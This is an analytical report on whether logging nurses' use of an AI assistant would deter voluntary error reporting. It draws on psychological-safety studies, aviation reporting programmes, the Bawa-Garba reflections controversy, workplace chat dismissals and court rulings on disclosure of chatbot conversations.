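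The review gives little support to the broad claim that psychological safety makes patients safer. It is a weaker test of the narrower claim that people who feel safe report more errors, because several of its nine studies measured something else, such as infections, staff injuries or whether patients got their medicines on time. Like Edmondson, the researchers who did count reported errors usually didn't know how many errors had occurred.

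One of the nine avoided this problem by giving everyone the same events to judge. Olivia Jung and colleagues showed 78 staff in a radiation oncology department five versions of a story about a patient with a pacemaker, ranging from ordinary care through three near misses to actual harm. Staff who felt psychologically safer were more willing to report the harmful event, with an odds ratio of 1.96, where 1 would mean no difference. For the two near misses closest to harm, the odds ratio was 1.60. Psychological safety made no clear difference for ordinary care or the mildest near miss.

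The estimates are rough, so the increase from 1.60 to 1.96 may be due to chance, and people don't always do what they say they would. But the pattern makes sense, because a nurse who doesn't regard a minor slip as a failure has no reason to report it, however safe he feels. If a log made nurses feel less safe, the hospital might lose reports of serious events and close calls before it lost reports of trivial ones.

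### When typing is easier than talking

One study of real reports seems to contradict the theory. Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Safety and Use of Incident Reporting Systems*, surveyed 89 staff in a radiation oncology department and linked their professions to the reports the department had received in 2018. Senior physicians felt safest, averaging 5.68 out of 7, and radiation therapists, who deliver the treatment, felt least safe, at 3.56. Yet physicians filed the fewest reports. The therapists filed 1.35 each, and the physicists and dosimetrists, who calculate and check the doses and also had low scores, filed 1.78.

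Physicians who didn't file reports may still have raised problems informally. One said he or she would take a big issue straight to the manager because that was quicker than filling in a form. Another told the colleague involved. A hospital that counted only formal reports would miss these conversations.

Staff with less power found such conversations harder, and in 24 interviews Jung and colleagues learned how the reporting system helped them. A therapist who saw a problem with a physician's plan could report it instead of raising it with the physician in person. Staff could report anonymously, but one therapist said that "even if you put your name on it, it feels safer" than explaining what happened in front of a committee. The system also made concerns harder for managers to ignore. A committee from across the department met weekly to review every report, and a nurse said that managers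 wouldn't act on a problem unless it was documented.

Reporting through a formal system can therefore take less courage than speaking face to face, but it is uncertain how much less it took here. Physicists and therapists may have reported more because they come across more errors when they check plans and deliver treatments. The researchers raised this possibility, but dividing reports by the number of staff doesn't settle it. They also had to leave out 74 of the 203 reports (36%) because the senders were anonymous, and those reports may well have come from the people who felt least safe.

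A comparison of professions also doesn't show how feeling safe affects an individual. Therapists as a group could report more than physicians, and the therapists who feel safer could still report more than those who don't. The pacemaker survey compared individuals, so both results can be true.

### What staff say stops them

Surveys suggest that fear is common among staff, though it is rarely the only reason they don't report mistakes. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* (Smit and Peddle, 2025) reviewed 16 studies from about a dozen countries. Nurses said they feared discipline, legal action, and losing their jobs or their colleagues' respect. How often such things happened varied widely. In one study, 53% of nurses said that coworkers blamed people for errors, compared with 25% in another.

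Some of the fear is based on experience. In *Evaluating incident learning systems and safety culture in two radiation oncology departments*, 69% of 94 staff thought their department had a no-blame culture. Of the 16 who disagreed, eight had faced some adverse action or seen a colleague face it.

Two surveys estimated how strongly such worries are associated with reporting. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses at a Chinese hospital. Of the 1,551 who had seen a near miss in the past year, only 31% had formally reported at least one. *Clinical incident reporting behaviors and associated factors among health professionals* (Yalew and Yitayew, 2021) asked 291 staff at an Ethiopian hospital whether they disclosed their errors to a colleague or someone in charge. In the table,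 an odds ratio below 1 means people with the worry were less likely to report or disclose.

| What staff believed | Survey | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The reporting system works well | Li and colleagues | 2.19 (1.84–2.60) |
| More barriers stand in the way of reporting | Li and colleagues | 0.67 (0.57–0.79) |
| Reporting may bring a legal penalty | Yalew and Yitayew | 0.3 (0.13–0.82) |
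| Reports get no feedback | Yalew and Yitayew | 0.3 (0.11–0.90) |
| Reporting may bring blame | Yalew and Yitayew | 0.4 (0.20–1.06) |

The Chinese figures compare nurses one standard deviation apart, which is a fairly ordinary difference. The average chance of having reported was 31%. It would be about 49% for a nurse whose opinion of the system was one standard deviation better, and about 23% for one whose barriers were one standard deviation greater. The 0.67 for barriers doesn't measure fear alone, because the barriers included lack of time and not knowing what counts as a near miss, as well as fear of blame, damage to working relationships and a worse professional evaluation.

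Li and colleagues also asked nurses whether they felt comfortable speaking up, for example by questioning a surgeon. The answers didn't help predict who had filed a report once the analysis included the other factors. This fits what happened in the radiation oncology department, where speaking up and filing a form were partly separate activities. But a frightening ward may deter reports by creating those barriers, and a single survey can't separate the effect of fear from the effect of the barriers.

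The Ethiopian odds ratios look more striking but are less reliable. Yalew and Yitayew counted people as good reporters only if they answered "always" to every question about disclosing errors, and just 36 did. Among staff who feared a legal penalty, 8 of 96 met this standard (8%), compared with 28 of the 195 others (14%). That difference became statistically significant only after adjustment for other factors, and the result for fear of blame wasn't significant even then. Also, 94% of staff said the hospital had no reporting form, so many would have had trouble filing a formal report even if they had wanted to.

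Both surveys relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour, and those who had never reported anything may have given fear as a respectable explanation. Still, lack of feedback mattered about as much as legal fear in Ethiopia, and in China reporting was most strongly linked to an easy, useful system. Managers who remove the threat of punishment but never respond to reports may not receive many more.

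### What carries over to an AI log

The mere existence of an AI log probably wouldn't frighten people, since the radiation oncology staff were reassured by a written record that could carry their names. But people have less control over the log. A therapist who files a report chooses what to write, when to write it and whether to sign. A nurse who asks the assistant about a drip has no such choices about what the log records, and he may not think of his question as an admission until someone reads it back to him.

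Edmondson's theory predicts that the nurse will hold back if he expects a reader to use the entry against him. How he expects the record to be used should matter more than whether it exists. Two wards could use identical logs. On the first, a safety pharmacist might read them to find faults in the assistant, while on the second, the ward manager might use them for annual appraisals. If the theory is right, voluntary reports should fall further on the second ward.

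No study here tests that prediction directly. None varied who could read a record or what readers could do with it, and none involved an AI log. Smit and Peddle cite the closest evidence, a survey in which nurses felt uneasy about who else could see what they disclosed in incident reports. This suggests that people care who reads their reports, but it doesn't show how many reports a hospital would lose as a result.

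The effect could also vary widely within one hospital. Harvard Magazine quotes Edmondson as saying that these differences arise in small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and depend on particular doctors and nurse managers. On a punitive ward, staff may already volunteer so little that logging would suppress few reports and reveal many hidden errors. But if nurses on an open ward began to doubt that their manager would treat mistakes the same way once they were logged, the hospital could lose reports from its most forthcoming staff. An average for the whole hospital might hide both effects.

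Psychological safety also concerns only a person's own team, and people outside it, such as a compliance officer or a court, might read the log. A nurse may trust his manager completely and still avoid typing that he gave a dose two hours late, because a lawyer might search for it later. He could truthfully answer on the usual questionnaire that his team doesn't hold mistakes against people. To find out whether the log worries him, the hospital would have to ask who he thinks will read it.

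## What happened when aviation began recording errors automatically?

The closest precedent for an AI log comes from aviation. Since the 1980s, US air traffic controllers have worked with software that detects when two aircraft get too close, and many airlines routinely review recordings of their pilots' flights. Pilots and controllers can also report their own mistakes under schemes that protect them from punishment. Aviation has therefore long had both automatic and voluntary reporting of errors, as a hospital with an AI log would.

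### A reporting system that the regulator pays for but doesn't run

In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed near Washington's Dulles airport, killing 92 people. A United Airlines flight had narrowly avoided an accident with the same cause a few weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines, according to *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*.

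The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, began a reporting programme in April 1975, according to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980). NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of it. The FAA pays for ASRS, NASA manages it and a contractor handles the reports. The Battelle Memorial Institute won that contract in April 1976 and brought in retired pilots and controllers, flight surgeons and aviation lawyers, according to the magazine *Aviation Safety*.

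The FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, so they have good reason not to confide in it. Michal Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, compares two ways of reporting the same near collision. If a pilot who broke a rule reports the near collision to the FAA's own system, the FAA can open a case based on that report. Reporting it to NASA instead may bring the pilot limited immunity.

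A report to NASA goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew fills in a form. Pilots send most of them.
2. Analysts, who are mostly retired pilots and controllers, decide whether the report needs an urgent warning or a detailed study. They sometimes call the reporter with questions, but they do not investigate the event themselves.
3. They remove the names of the people and the airline. The strip of the form that identifies the reporter goes back to the reporter as proof of receipt. Even the airport may become "ZZZ", which AOPA's *Secret is safe* describes as an in-joke among pilots.
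4. NASA adds the anonymous version to a database open to researchers and journalists, and publishes instructive cases in a newsletter.

The immunity is only partial. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still take action against the pilot, but it will not suspend the pilot's certificate, so the pilot can keep flying. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations don't qualify, and the pilot has to file a report within ten days. Since NASA does not pass on names, the immunity is useful mainly to pilots whose mistakes someone else may have noticed.

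Tamuz found that pilots respond to this incentive in different ways. Some send a few terse lines, such as the altitude they strayed from, apparently just to protect themselves. Others who broke a rule explain in detail how a near accident happened. A third group describes dangers that involved no violation, although these pilots gain nothing from the immunity. Immunity evidently isn't the only reason people write to NASA, and it doesn't guarantee a useful report.

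Keeping the reporting system separate from the regulator also has drawbacks. Reports to ASRS showed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance. The reports didn't reach the right people at the FAA, which took no corrective action until after several accidents. Removing the airline's name from reports also prevents anyone from using the database to find problems specific to one airline.

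American Airlines, its pilots' union and the FAA tried to avoid that second problem with a joint programme inside the airline. The FAA doesn't give participants immunity, but it reprimands them for unintentional violations instead of imposing a harsher penalty. The airline learns what went wrong in its own operations and can rewrite a confusing procedure or urge a pilot to retrain. Unlike ASRS, the programme requires pilots to trust the regulator.

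### Software that notices controllers' errors

Air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft a set distance apart, and the FAA calls a failure to do so an operational error. In 1983 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, found that many of these errors went unreported. It also noted that the FAA used them to judge controllers' proficiency, so controllers who reported their own errors supplied evidence for their own assessments.

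By 1986 the FAA had software in its control centres that automatically detected when an aircraft failed to keep its assigned distance. In a 1987 study, Tamuz examined how computer surveillance affected safety reporting. In her 2004 chapter, she cites that study for the finding that the number of voluntary reports fluctuates with people's perceived incentives to report, but she does not state whether reports rose or fell when the software arrived.

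She says automatic detection counts errors more reliably, while voluntary reports reveal more about their causes, as they do in hospitals. Reports to ASRS, for example, drew attention to the danger of being distracted by drinking coffee in the cockpit, which contributed to a rule against such activities.

The software's precise definition of an error also limited what the FAA could learn. It mostly picked up conditions that safety staff already knew about. In one case, two aircraft came dangerously close over New York's La Guardia airport. A report would have been a useful warning, but controllers did not file one because the controller had technically done nothing wrong, so the incident didn't meet the formal definition of an operational error.

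Staff also filed similar events under different headings depending on whom they held responsible. If two aircraft got too close, staff might record an operational error by the controller or a "pilot deviation". These went into separate databases, which made shared causes harder to find. A hospital could repeat this mistake with its AI log. If it filed the nurse's override of the weight warning under staff errors and the assistant's use of an outdated weight under software faults, people might not notice that both came from the same patient record.

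### Why recording could increase reporting

If reporting an error protects people from punishment, surveillance gives them a stronger reason to report because it makes them more likely to be caught, though it may also make them more guarded.

Suppose a pilot who has broken a rule faces a 30-day suspension if the FAA finds out, and dislikes filing a report about as much as losing one day's flying. The table compares the expected loss from keeping quiet with the loss from reporting, assuming that a protected report removes the whole suspension.

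| Chance that the FAA finds out anyway | Cost of keeping quiet | Cost of a protected report | Cost of an unprotected report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 days | 1 day | 31 days |
| 50% | 15 days | 1 day | 31 days |

When the FAA is unlikely to find out about an error, the pilot does slightly better by keeping quiet. Once automatic detection raises the chance to 50%, filing a protected report becomes much better than keeping quiet. Under these assumptions, an unprotected report is never worthwhile, even with perfect detection, because it turns a possible suspension into a certain one. The same software could therefore bring in more reports if the policy protects them and none if it doesn't.

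The model leaves out honesty, professional pride and concern for other people, all of which must have motivated the pilots who had nothing to gain by writing to NASA. It also assumes that the pilot knows the odds of detection. People may not know what the software can detect, so some might report errors it would have missed.

If they do know, the extra reports will mostly concern errors that the organisation would have discovered anyway. A hospital, for example, might promise not to discipline nurses who promptly report their own mistaken overrides. The log gives a nurse a new reason to report an override, because a reviewer may find it, but no new reason to report that he almost hung the wrong bag of potassium, which never appeared in the log. Total reports could rise while the number of sole-source reports stayed the same or fell.

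### Controllers get a programme of their own

The ASRS immunity that Tamuz describes is for pilots. Controllers could also report to NASA, but few did. They submitted 8,077 reports directly between 2001 and 2011, with a peak of 1,689 in 2006, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

In July 2008 the FAA, which both regulates aviation and employs air traffic controllers, started the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP). By October 2010 the programme covered all its facilities. Controllers file reports on a website. Analysts remove the controllers' names and pass the reports to a committee with one member from FAA management, one from the controllers' union and one from the FAA office that oversees air traffic safety. All three must agree on a decision. Once they accept a report, the FAA can't discipline the controller for that event, though the committee can recommend training. The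 protection doesn't cover gross negligence or illegal acts.

ATSAP received 8,474 reports in 2010, five times as many as controllers had sent directly to NASA in their busiest reporting year. Direct reports fell to 56 in 2011, so some ATSAP reports replaced reports to NASA, but most of the increase must have come from people or events that NASA would not otherwise have heard about.

FAA control centres had by then used automatic detection for more than twenty years without getting anything like this number of voluntary reports from controllers. Protection is a plausible explanation for the jump, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ATSAP also gave controllers a convenient website, a union representative on each committee and a good chance of getting problems fixed. The FAA introduced the programme in stages, so it could have compared facilities that had it with those that didn't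 yet have it. DOT OIG, the transport department's inspector general, gave no such comparison in its 2012 audit.

Recorded operational errors also rose, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in 2010, an increase of 53%. The FAA told the auditors that most of the increase came from better reporting, not worse performance by controllers. Its head, Randy Babbitt, had publicly given the same explanation in early 2011. But safety experts told CBS News that the FAA generally left ATSAP reports out of its official count of errors, so the new programme could not simply account for the rise.

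That objection is serious, but ATSAP might still have increased the official count indirectly, if controllers who felt safer also became more open with their supervisors. Neither side offered evidence of this. According to Jansen (2013), the FAA then changed how it reported and analysed close encounters in January 2012 and announced another "dramatic increase" in reports. Because the counting changed so much, the totals are weak evidence of whether controllers were making more mistakes.

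The audit provides better evidence that controllers were reporting events the FAA did not know about. In fiscal year 2011, the review committees classified 3,194 event reports as "known", meaning the event was already in the FAA's official database, and 5,279 as "unknown". The auditors estimated, with a wide margin of error, that local managers had heard about the events in about 302 of the unknown reports. That leaves nearly 5,000 reports of events that apparently were neither in the database nor known to local managers.

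Some of those reports may have described the same event, and some may have been wrong. ATSAP also covered airport towers and approach control, while the software that Tamuz describes was in the control centres. The figures therefore don't show how many of the reported errors happened where the software was monitoring and how many happened elsewhere.

### Protected reports are hard to check

DOT OIG thought the FAA had gone too far in protecting controllers. Its auditors had several complaints:

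- **The reports were often unverified.** When an event was unknown to the official database, committees did not ask the facility about it. Any trend the FAA found in these reports might be unreliable.
- **Managers received too little detail.** One asked for information about operational errors at his own facility. The version he got had the times and controllers' positions removed, and he couldn't use it for any significant analysis.
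- **Committees rarely required training.** They assigned it in 108 of about 8,500 cases in 2011. They refused it for a trainee who had let a small plane and a Boeing 737 get seriously close, because the trainee had no "performance history". The trainee had been certified for that position for eight days.
- **The programme could look like an amnesty.** Committees had accepted reports about a controller who watched a video player on duty and another who fell asleep. They had rejected only eight of more than 28,000 event reports under the clause that covers gross negligence.

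Controllers had 24 hours to report events that the FAA might learn about from other sources. The auditors also found that committees sometimes ignored late filing, on instructions from management, to make the programme more acceptable to staff. A self-interested controller could therefore say nothing, wait to see whether anyone noticed the error, and claim protection once discovery looked likely. Automatic detection would then encourage controllers to report the errors it caught, while leaving them free to keep quiet about the rest.

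The FAA agreed to fix several of the problems but refused to verify every report. If an analyst called a facility about an event its managers hadn't noticed, the call could identify the controller. Committee members also worried that managers might guess why a controller was suddenly taking a training course. Many controllers regarded the training as a punishment anyway.

In the dispute over the sleeping controller, the auditors treated the reported nap as misconduct that a manager should deal with. The FAA answered that there were mitigating circumstances, and that the report had led it to correct several wider problems. If the controller had expected discipline, the FAA might never have heard about the nap or the problems behind it.

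The FAA also defended people who reported often. The auditors had found six employees with more than 100 reports each and thought that repeat reporters deserved closer scrutiny. When the FAA installed new software in its control centres, some controllers filed dozens of reports about how it behaved, and the FAA said these were invaluable for finding programming faults early. A hospital that has just introduced an AI assistant needs users who report this often. If it treated the number of reports a nurse files as a sign of poor performance, it would discourage the users who were finding the assistant's faults.

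Neither side was entirely right about verification. Leaving half the data unchecked is a weakness in a safety programme, but a rule that exposed reporters could leave the FAA with fewer reports to check. An automatic record can partly solve this problem. If a nurse confidentially reports that the assistant gave him a wrong dose, a safety pharmacist with access to the log can confirm it without calling the ward. This works only if the pharmacist can keep the matter from the ward manager, and it doesn't help with events missing from the log.

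### Airlines record the flight but restrict the readers

Airlines' flight data programmes collect far more than software that only measures the distance between aircraft. They can record engine thrust, fuel, cabin pressure and the weather, along with some of the pilots' actions, such as autopilot settings and when they transmit on the radio, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024).

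Palermo (2016), in *Technoculture*, studied how the safety department of a large UK airline used such recordings. Four people analysed the data at the airline's central offices. All had been pilots, which they thought gave them credibility with the crews. They could investigate when a pilot asked them to, when someone filed a safety report or when they spotted something odd themselves. So a pilot who didn't report an event couldn't count on it staying hidden.

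Managers described the approach as a "just culture", a policy of punishing recklessness and deliberate violations but not honest mistakes. In one case, the recordings showed that pilots were touching down unusually far along some runways. This was harmless on long runways, but the habit could become dangerous on short ones. The data team marked the landing points on satellite images and sent them to the crews, asking how they felt about them. A formal warning would have been easier, but the managers wanted pilots to think about the habit without feeling shamed.

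One manager believed that the recordings encouraged candour, because pilots knew that everything was being watched and this "in a subtle way helps them be honest". Staff filed almost 30,000 safety reports in the year before Palermo's research, so monitoring had clearly not silenced them. But Palermo formally interviewed people in the safety department, not the pilots whose flights they analysed, and the airline had no unmonitored group for comparison. The company that built the airline's reporting software said reports rose by more than 50% soon after the airline adopted it, but that increase came after reporting became easier, not after monitoring began.

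When the same managers wanted to observe ordinary flights from inside the cockpit, they trained a fellow pilot to do it, because they knew crews would be on their best behaviour in front of a manager or training captain.

British Airways designed its safety information system with its pilots' union and other employee representatives from the start, according to Duke (2001) in *A Long-Standing, Successful Aviation Safety Reporting System*. David Stevens, a British Airways captain, knew his bosses would review his flights, but he told Orr for *Toward Safer Skies* that the monitoring had helped "all of us" fly more safely. He is only one pilot, and he was speaking on the record about his employer.

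An airline can restrict access further by appointing a gatekeeper, such as a pilot the union trusts, who alone can match a recording to its crew. Analysts can then study hard landings without knowing who made them. If they need an explanation, the gatekeeper asks the pilot and passes on the answer without the name. An agreement with the union can set out when, if ever, the gatekeeper must reveal an identity, so that pilots know the terms before their flights are recorded. A hospital could give the same role to a senior nurse outside the ward's management. The assistant's developers could then learn why a nurse overrode a warning without the nurse's manager finding out who it was.

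The regulator also has to limit how it uses the recordings, since an airline's promise means little if the FAA can use the same recording to punish the pilot. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* recounts that in 1998 the FAA announced it would not ordinarily use data from airlines' flight data programmes for enforcement against the airlines or their pilots. Two years later Congress told the FAA to write rules protecting airlines and employees when voluntary programmes revealed a violation. The word "ordinarily" left room for exceptions, and the FAA's policy did not stop anyone from seeking the data for a lawsuit after an accident.

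These protections took years to negotiate, even though flight data are in one respect less personal than an AI log, because they contain no embarrassing questions or typed admissions. The nurse's hospital might need tighter limits on who can read its logs to get the same candour.

Automatic recording has not made voluntary reports unnecessary. The National Academies list a voluntary, non-punitive reporting system as a required part of an organisation's safety management. But even in aviation, people can become less willing to use one. According to Whittingham's *Inconvenient truths*, regulators were worried by March 2022 that voluntary reports had fallen by more than the drop in flying during the pandemic could explain. Whittingham, who heads the UK Flight Safety Committee, asked why pilots no longer seemed prepared to take the risk of speaking up.

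## What happens when a record of mistakes can be used against the person?

In 2018 many British doctors stopped writing candidly about their mistakes, or said they had stopped. They believed, mostly wrongly but with some basis, that prosecutors had used a trainee's own written reflections to convict her of manslaughter.

### What happened to Hadiza Bawa-Garba's reflections

Jack Adcock, aged six, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in February 2011. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician who had recently returned from maternity leave, was treating him. Staff recognised the sepsis late, and other things went wrong at the hospital that day, including a problem with the system for reporting test results. In November 2015 a jury convicted Bawa-Garba of gross negligence manslaughter, and she received a two-year suspended sentence.

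A tribunal later suspended her from practice for a year. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, thought this too lenient, and on 25 January 2018 it persuaded the High Court to strike her off. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August.

Trainee doctors in Britain keep an "e-portfolio", an online file in which they reflect on their work, including what went wrong. There were several different records in Bawa-Garba's case, and they were treated differently, but news reports suggested that her e-portfolio had been used against her at the trial.

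| Record | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Her written reflections in the e-portfolio | Neither side put them in evidence at the trial |
| Trainers' assessments of her, also in the e-portfolio | An expert witness for the defence saw some |
| Her conversation with the duty consultant after the death | His notes of it formed part of his evidence |
| A "trainee encounter form" that she had not signed | It was attached to his evidence, but neither side referred to it and the jury did not consider it |
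| Other personal reflections | She chose to show them to the tribunal as proof that she had learned |

Most of this comes from *E-portfolios, reflections and the case of Dr Bawa-Garba* by Bradshaw, who advised the organisation that defended Bawa-Garba. But the prosecution's barrister agreed that the reflections played no part in the trial, according to *Revealed*, an article in Pulse, a magazine for GPs (family doctors). Pulse also obtained the judge's 160-page summing-up, which doesn't mention the reflections. According to her supervisor, Bawa-Garba had wanted them included in the defence's evidence.

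Even careful publications got this wrong. The magazine Pulse later wrote that her reflections had informed the experts at the trial, although the defence expert had told it that the part of the portfolio he saw contained no reflections.

The consultant's notes are harder to dismiss. A doctor who helped to break the original story wrote in the Royal College of Physicians' *The role of reflection in the post Bawa-Garba era* (2018) that the consultant and the trainee talked in a hospital canteen. The consultant wrote up the conversation, the hospital's investigation used his notes, and he became a prosecution witness. Nobody knows whether his account influenced the jury. But the trainee had discussed a child's death with a senior colleague, as the system encouraged her to do, and notes of that discussion ended up in a criminal case.

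Some doctors responded by refusing to write reflections and offering to talk instead. This was an odd precaution, because the account that reached the court was a version of what she had said aloud.

### Half of GPs in one survey said they had changed, but another survey found no change in intentions

In April 2018, Pulse asked its readers whether they had "stopped or adapted" the reflections they write for their annual appraisals because of the Bawa-Garba case. Of the 682 GPs who answered, 351 (51%) said yes, 284 said no and the rest didn't know, according to Pulse's *Over half of GPs change or stop reflections following Bawa-Garba case*.

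The figure covers very different reactions. One GP left out dates and patients' ages so nobody could link an entry to a case. Another had removed some reflections and planned to write only positive ones in future. A third, close to retirement, had stopped reflecting altogether. Leaving out identifying details may have done little harm, since official guidance also told doctors to anonymise their entries, but keeping only positive reflections would remove exactly the material that others could learn from. Pulse did not ask which kind of change each GP had made.

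Pulse's readers also chose whether to take part, so the survey can't establish what share of all GPs changed. But Pulse asked the question alongside 27 others on various subjects and offered a coffee machine as a prize, which should have attracted some people with no strong feelings about the case.

*Trainee engagement with reflection in online portfolios* (Emery, Jackson and Herrick, 2021) reports interviews with seven trainee GPs and four of the doctors who train them, all in South Yorkshire, between March and June 2018. Trainees are encouraged to file a "significant event analysis" after a serious error or a near miss, explaining what happened and what they will do differently. All seven trainees were reluctant to file these about mistakes. One called these analyses the most useful reflections she had done, but said "I won't do those anymore which is a shame".

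The trainers had changed too. One now suggested leaving out entries that someone might use against the trainee. A calm trainer can reassure a frightened trainee, but these trainers were also frightened, and none felt secure enough to reassure anyone else.

Emery and colleagues did not look at the portfolios, so they could not check how many entries had disappeared. In six of the seven trainee interviews, the interviewer raised the subject by mentioning a high-profile case about reflection. Four of the trainees had qualified abroad, and some of them identified strongly with Bawa-Garba, who was born in Nigeria. They may have been more worried than the average trainee, and perhaps had more reason to be.

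The third study had a baseline because it began before the High Court's decision. Medisauskaite, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-sectional exploration of the impact of the Dr Bawa-Garba case*, analysed questionnaires from 474 doctors in England, which they had been collecting since September 2017 to evaluate a GMC training programme. They later divided the doctors into those who answered before the High Court struck Dr Bawa-Garba off (253), between then and her successful appeal (149), and after the appeal (71).

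On a seven-point scale, doctors' confidence that the GMC's disciplinary procedures produce fair outcomes was 1.1 points lower in the middle period than at the start, and still 0.5 points lower after the appeal. Their broader view of the GMC fell by half a point, then recovered almost completely.

The survey found no significant change in doctors' intentions to reflect on their practice or raise concerns. It also found no change in their attitudes to either activity once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. For attitudes to raising concerns, the likely range was from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.3, which rules out a large drop.

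Timing can't explain why this result differs from the other two, because the 149 doctors in the middle group answered during the same months as Pulse's readers and Emery's trainees. Differences between the samples may explain part of it. A third of the 474 doctors had worked in the UK for more than 21 years, while trainees depend on their portfolios to qualify. The survey's three groups contained different people, so it could not show whether any one doctor had changed their mind. Some doctors may also not have wanted to admit to a GMC-funded project that they had stopped reflecting, although they were willing to tell it that the GMC was unfair.

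The wording of the questions probably matters more. Medisauskaite and colleagues asked doctors whether they agreed with statements such as "I intend to reflect on my practice". UK doctors have to reflect to keep their licence, so nearly all would intend to. Even the GP who now wrote only positive reflections could have fully agreed. All three results can be true if doctors kept reflecting but many wrote down less about their errors.

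A hospital that introduced an AI log could be misled in the same way. If it asked nurses whether they still intended to report problems, most would say yes, but it would learn more by asking whether they had left anything out of their last report.

None of these studies counted the mistakes that doctors recorded before and after January 2018, so the amount of learning lost is unknown.

### BT searched three months of messages

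Doctors' portfolios contain only what doctors choose to write. Workplace chat is closer to an AI log, because it accumulates as people work and they seldom think about who might read it later.

In January 2025 someone reported misuse of Microsoft Teams at a Dundee contact centre run by BT, the British telecommunications company. Investigators searched messages back to the start of October for language that looked worrying, without interviewing the people who wrote them. BT dismissed twelve employees as a result, according to the Employment Tribunal in *Mr J Caird v British Telecommunications Plc*.

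BT dismissed two employees for inciting violence and hate, apparently as a result of the same search. They had replied in support of a colleague's angry message that, taken literally, implied violence, as PJH Law's *In Khokhar & Miller v British Telecommunications Plc* explains. A tribunal found both dismissals unfair and awarded the employees £26,396 and £31,553, and the judge said the managers had "a completely closed mind", as Illingworth reports. BT had not trained its staff to use the platform, according to Vioque (2026), in *BT To Pay £58K To Staff Members Fired Over Chat Remarks*.

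Jack Caird, a customer service adviser, also won his case. One of his messages looked racist, but it used a common nickname for supporters of Dundee United football club, and the manager who heard his case accepted this. In another chat, Caird had questioned why Islamophobia Awareness Month needed a whole month, and a colleague had replied with a remark about bombing it. Managers held it against Caird that he hadn't reported his colleagues' remarks. The manager who dismissed him admitted that the outcome might have been different if he had. But BT had never put that charge to him, or told staff in its policies that failing to report a colleague could count as misconduct.

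An AI log could create the same problem. If the nurse's AI assistant suggests a dangerous dose and he simply ignores it, the log will show that he saw the suggestion, but there will be no incident report from him. If the next patient is harmed, the hospital could blame him for his silence. Knowing this, he might report the suggestion at once, but he might also use the assistant as little as possible.

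The employees in the BT cases lost their jobs over remarks to colleagues, so the cases don't show that employers punish people for admitting errors. Caird's tribunal objected to how BT investigated and what it concluded, not to BT reading the messages. Employers can also win such cases. Irwin Mitchell's *Employee with ADHD dismissed for sending offensive messages* describes one in which a tribunal rejected the unfair dismissal claim of a man who had repeatedly abused colleagues in online chat.

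Even so, the employees who won had already lost their jobs, and Caird's compensation was only £10,926. Someone deciding what to type into a work system may care more about avoiding such a case than about whether they could win it.

### Courts are starting to see AI conversations

A US court has already ordered the disclosure of chatbot conversations on a large scale. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because news organisations suing the company over copyright wanted it as evidence. OpenAI said the order did not affect its Enterprise customers, and the duty to keep new conversations ended that September. Wang later ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who were not involved in the dispute. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld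 her decision in January 2026.

Two rulings in February 2026 reached different results on whether people had to disclose material from their own use of chatbots. In United States v. Heppner, Judge Jed Rakoff held that a man charged with fraud could not withhold from prosecutors the documents he had produced with the chatbot Claude while thinking about his defence. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that the man had not used it on his lawyers' instructions, and that its terms did not promise confidentiality. In Warner v. Gilbarco, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a plaintiff who had no lawyer to hand over material about using ChatGPT for the case, because it was part of preparing for litigation.

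Neither ruling offers much protection to a nurse who asks an AI assistant about a drip. He isn't writing to a lawyer, and there is no lawsuit yet to prepare for, so the Michigan reasoning would not obviously cover his question.

Merely using AI can be held against someone. Illingworth describes a woman who brought allegations of sexual harassment to a London employment tribunal. She had no lawyer and her first language was Greek, and she wrote her witness statement with ChatGPT. The other side objected, alleging "misuse of AI-Generated content". A tribunal may not accept such an argument, and this one concerned a statement written for the case rather than a log of her work. But a worker who hears about it might reasonably decide to keep quiet about using AI.

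These cases come close to the one that would matter most here, in which an employer disciplines someone for what they typed into an AI tool at work. Illingworth observed on 30 September 2026 that no such case had been proved. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because most disciplinary meetings never become public, and there is no judgment when an employee accepts a warning over a log entry.

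### When AI companies contact the police

AI companies can also pass conversations to the police without being asked. In September 2026 police in Florida arrested a woman after Anthropic detected messages in which she told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun, and contacted the authorities. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police, and in February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

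Both cases appear in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026), which compared 27 public documents from six US companies that offer consumer chatbots.

| Company | When it may disclose a conversation without a request |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others, after trained staff have reviewed the conversation |
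| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury, and crimes against the company, its staff or its customers |
| Meta | Emergencies, but also protecting rights and property or preventing fraud |
| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public |
| xAI | Protecting people's safety, or the rights and property of the company and others |

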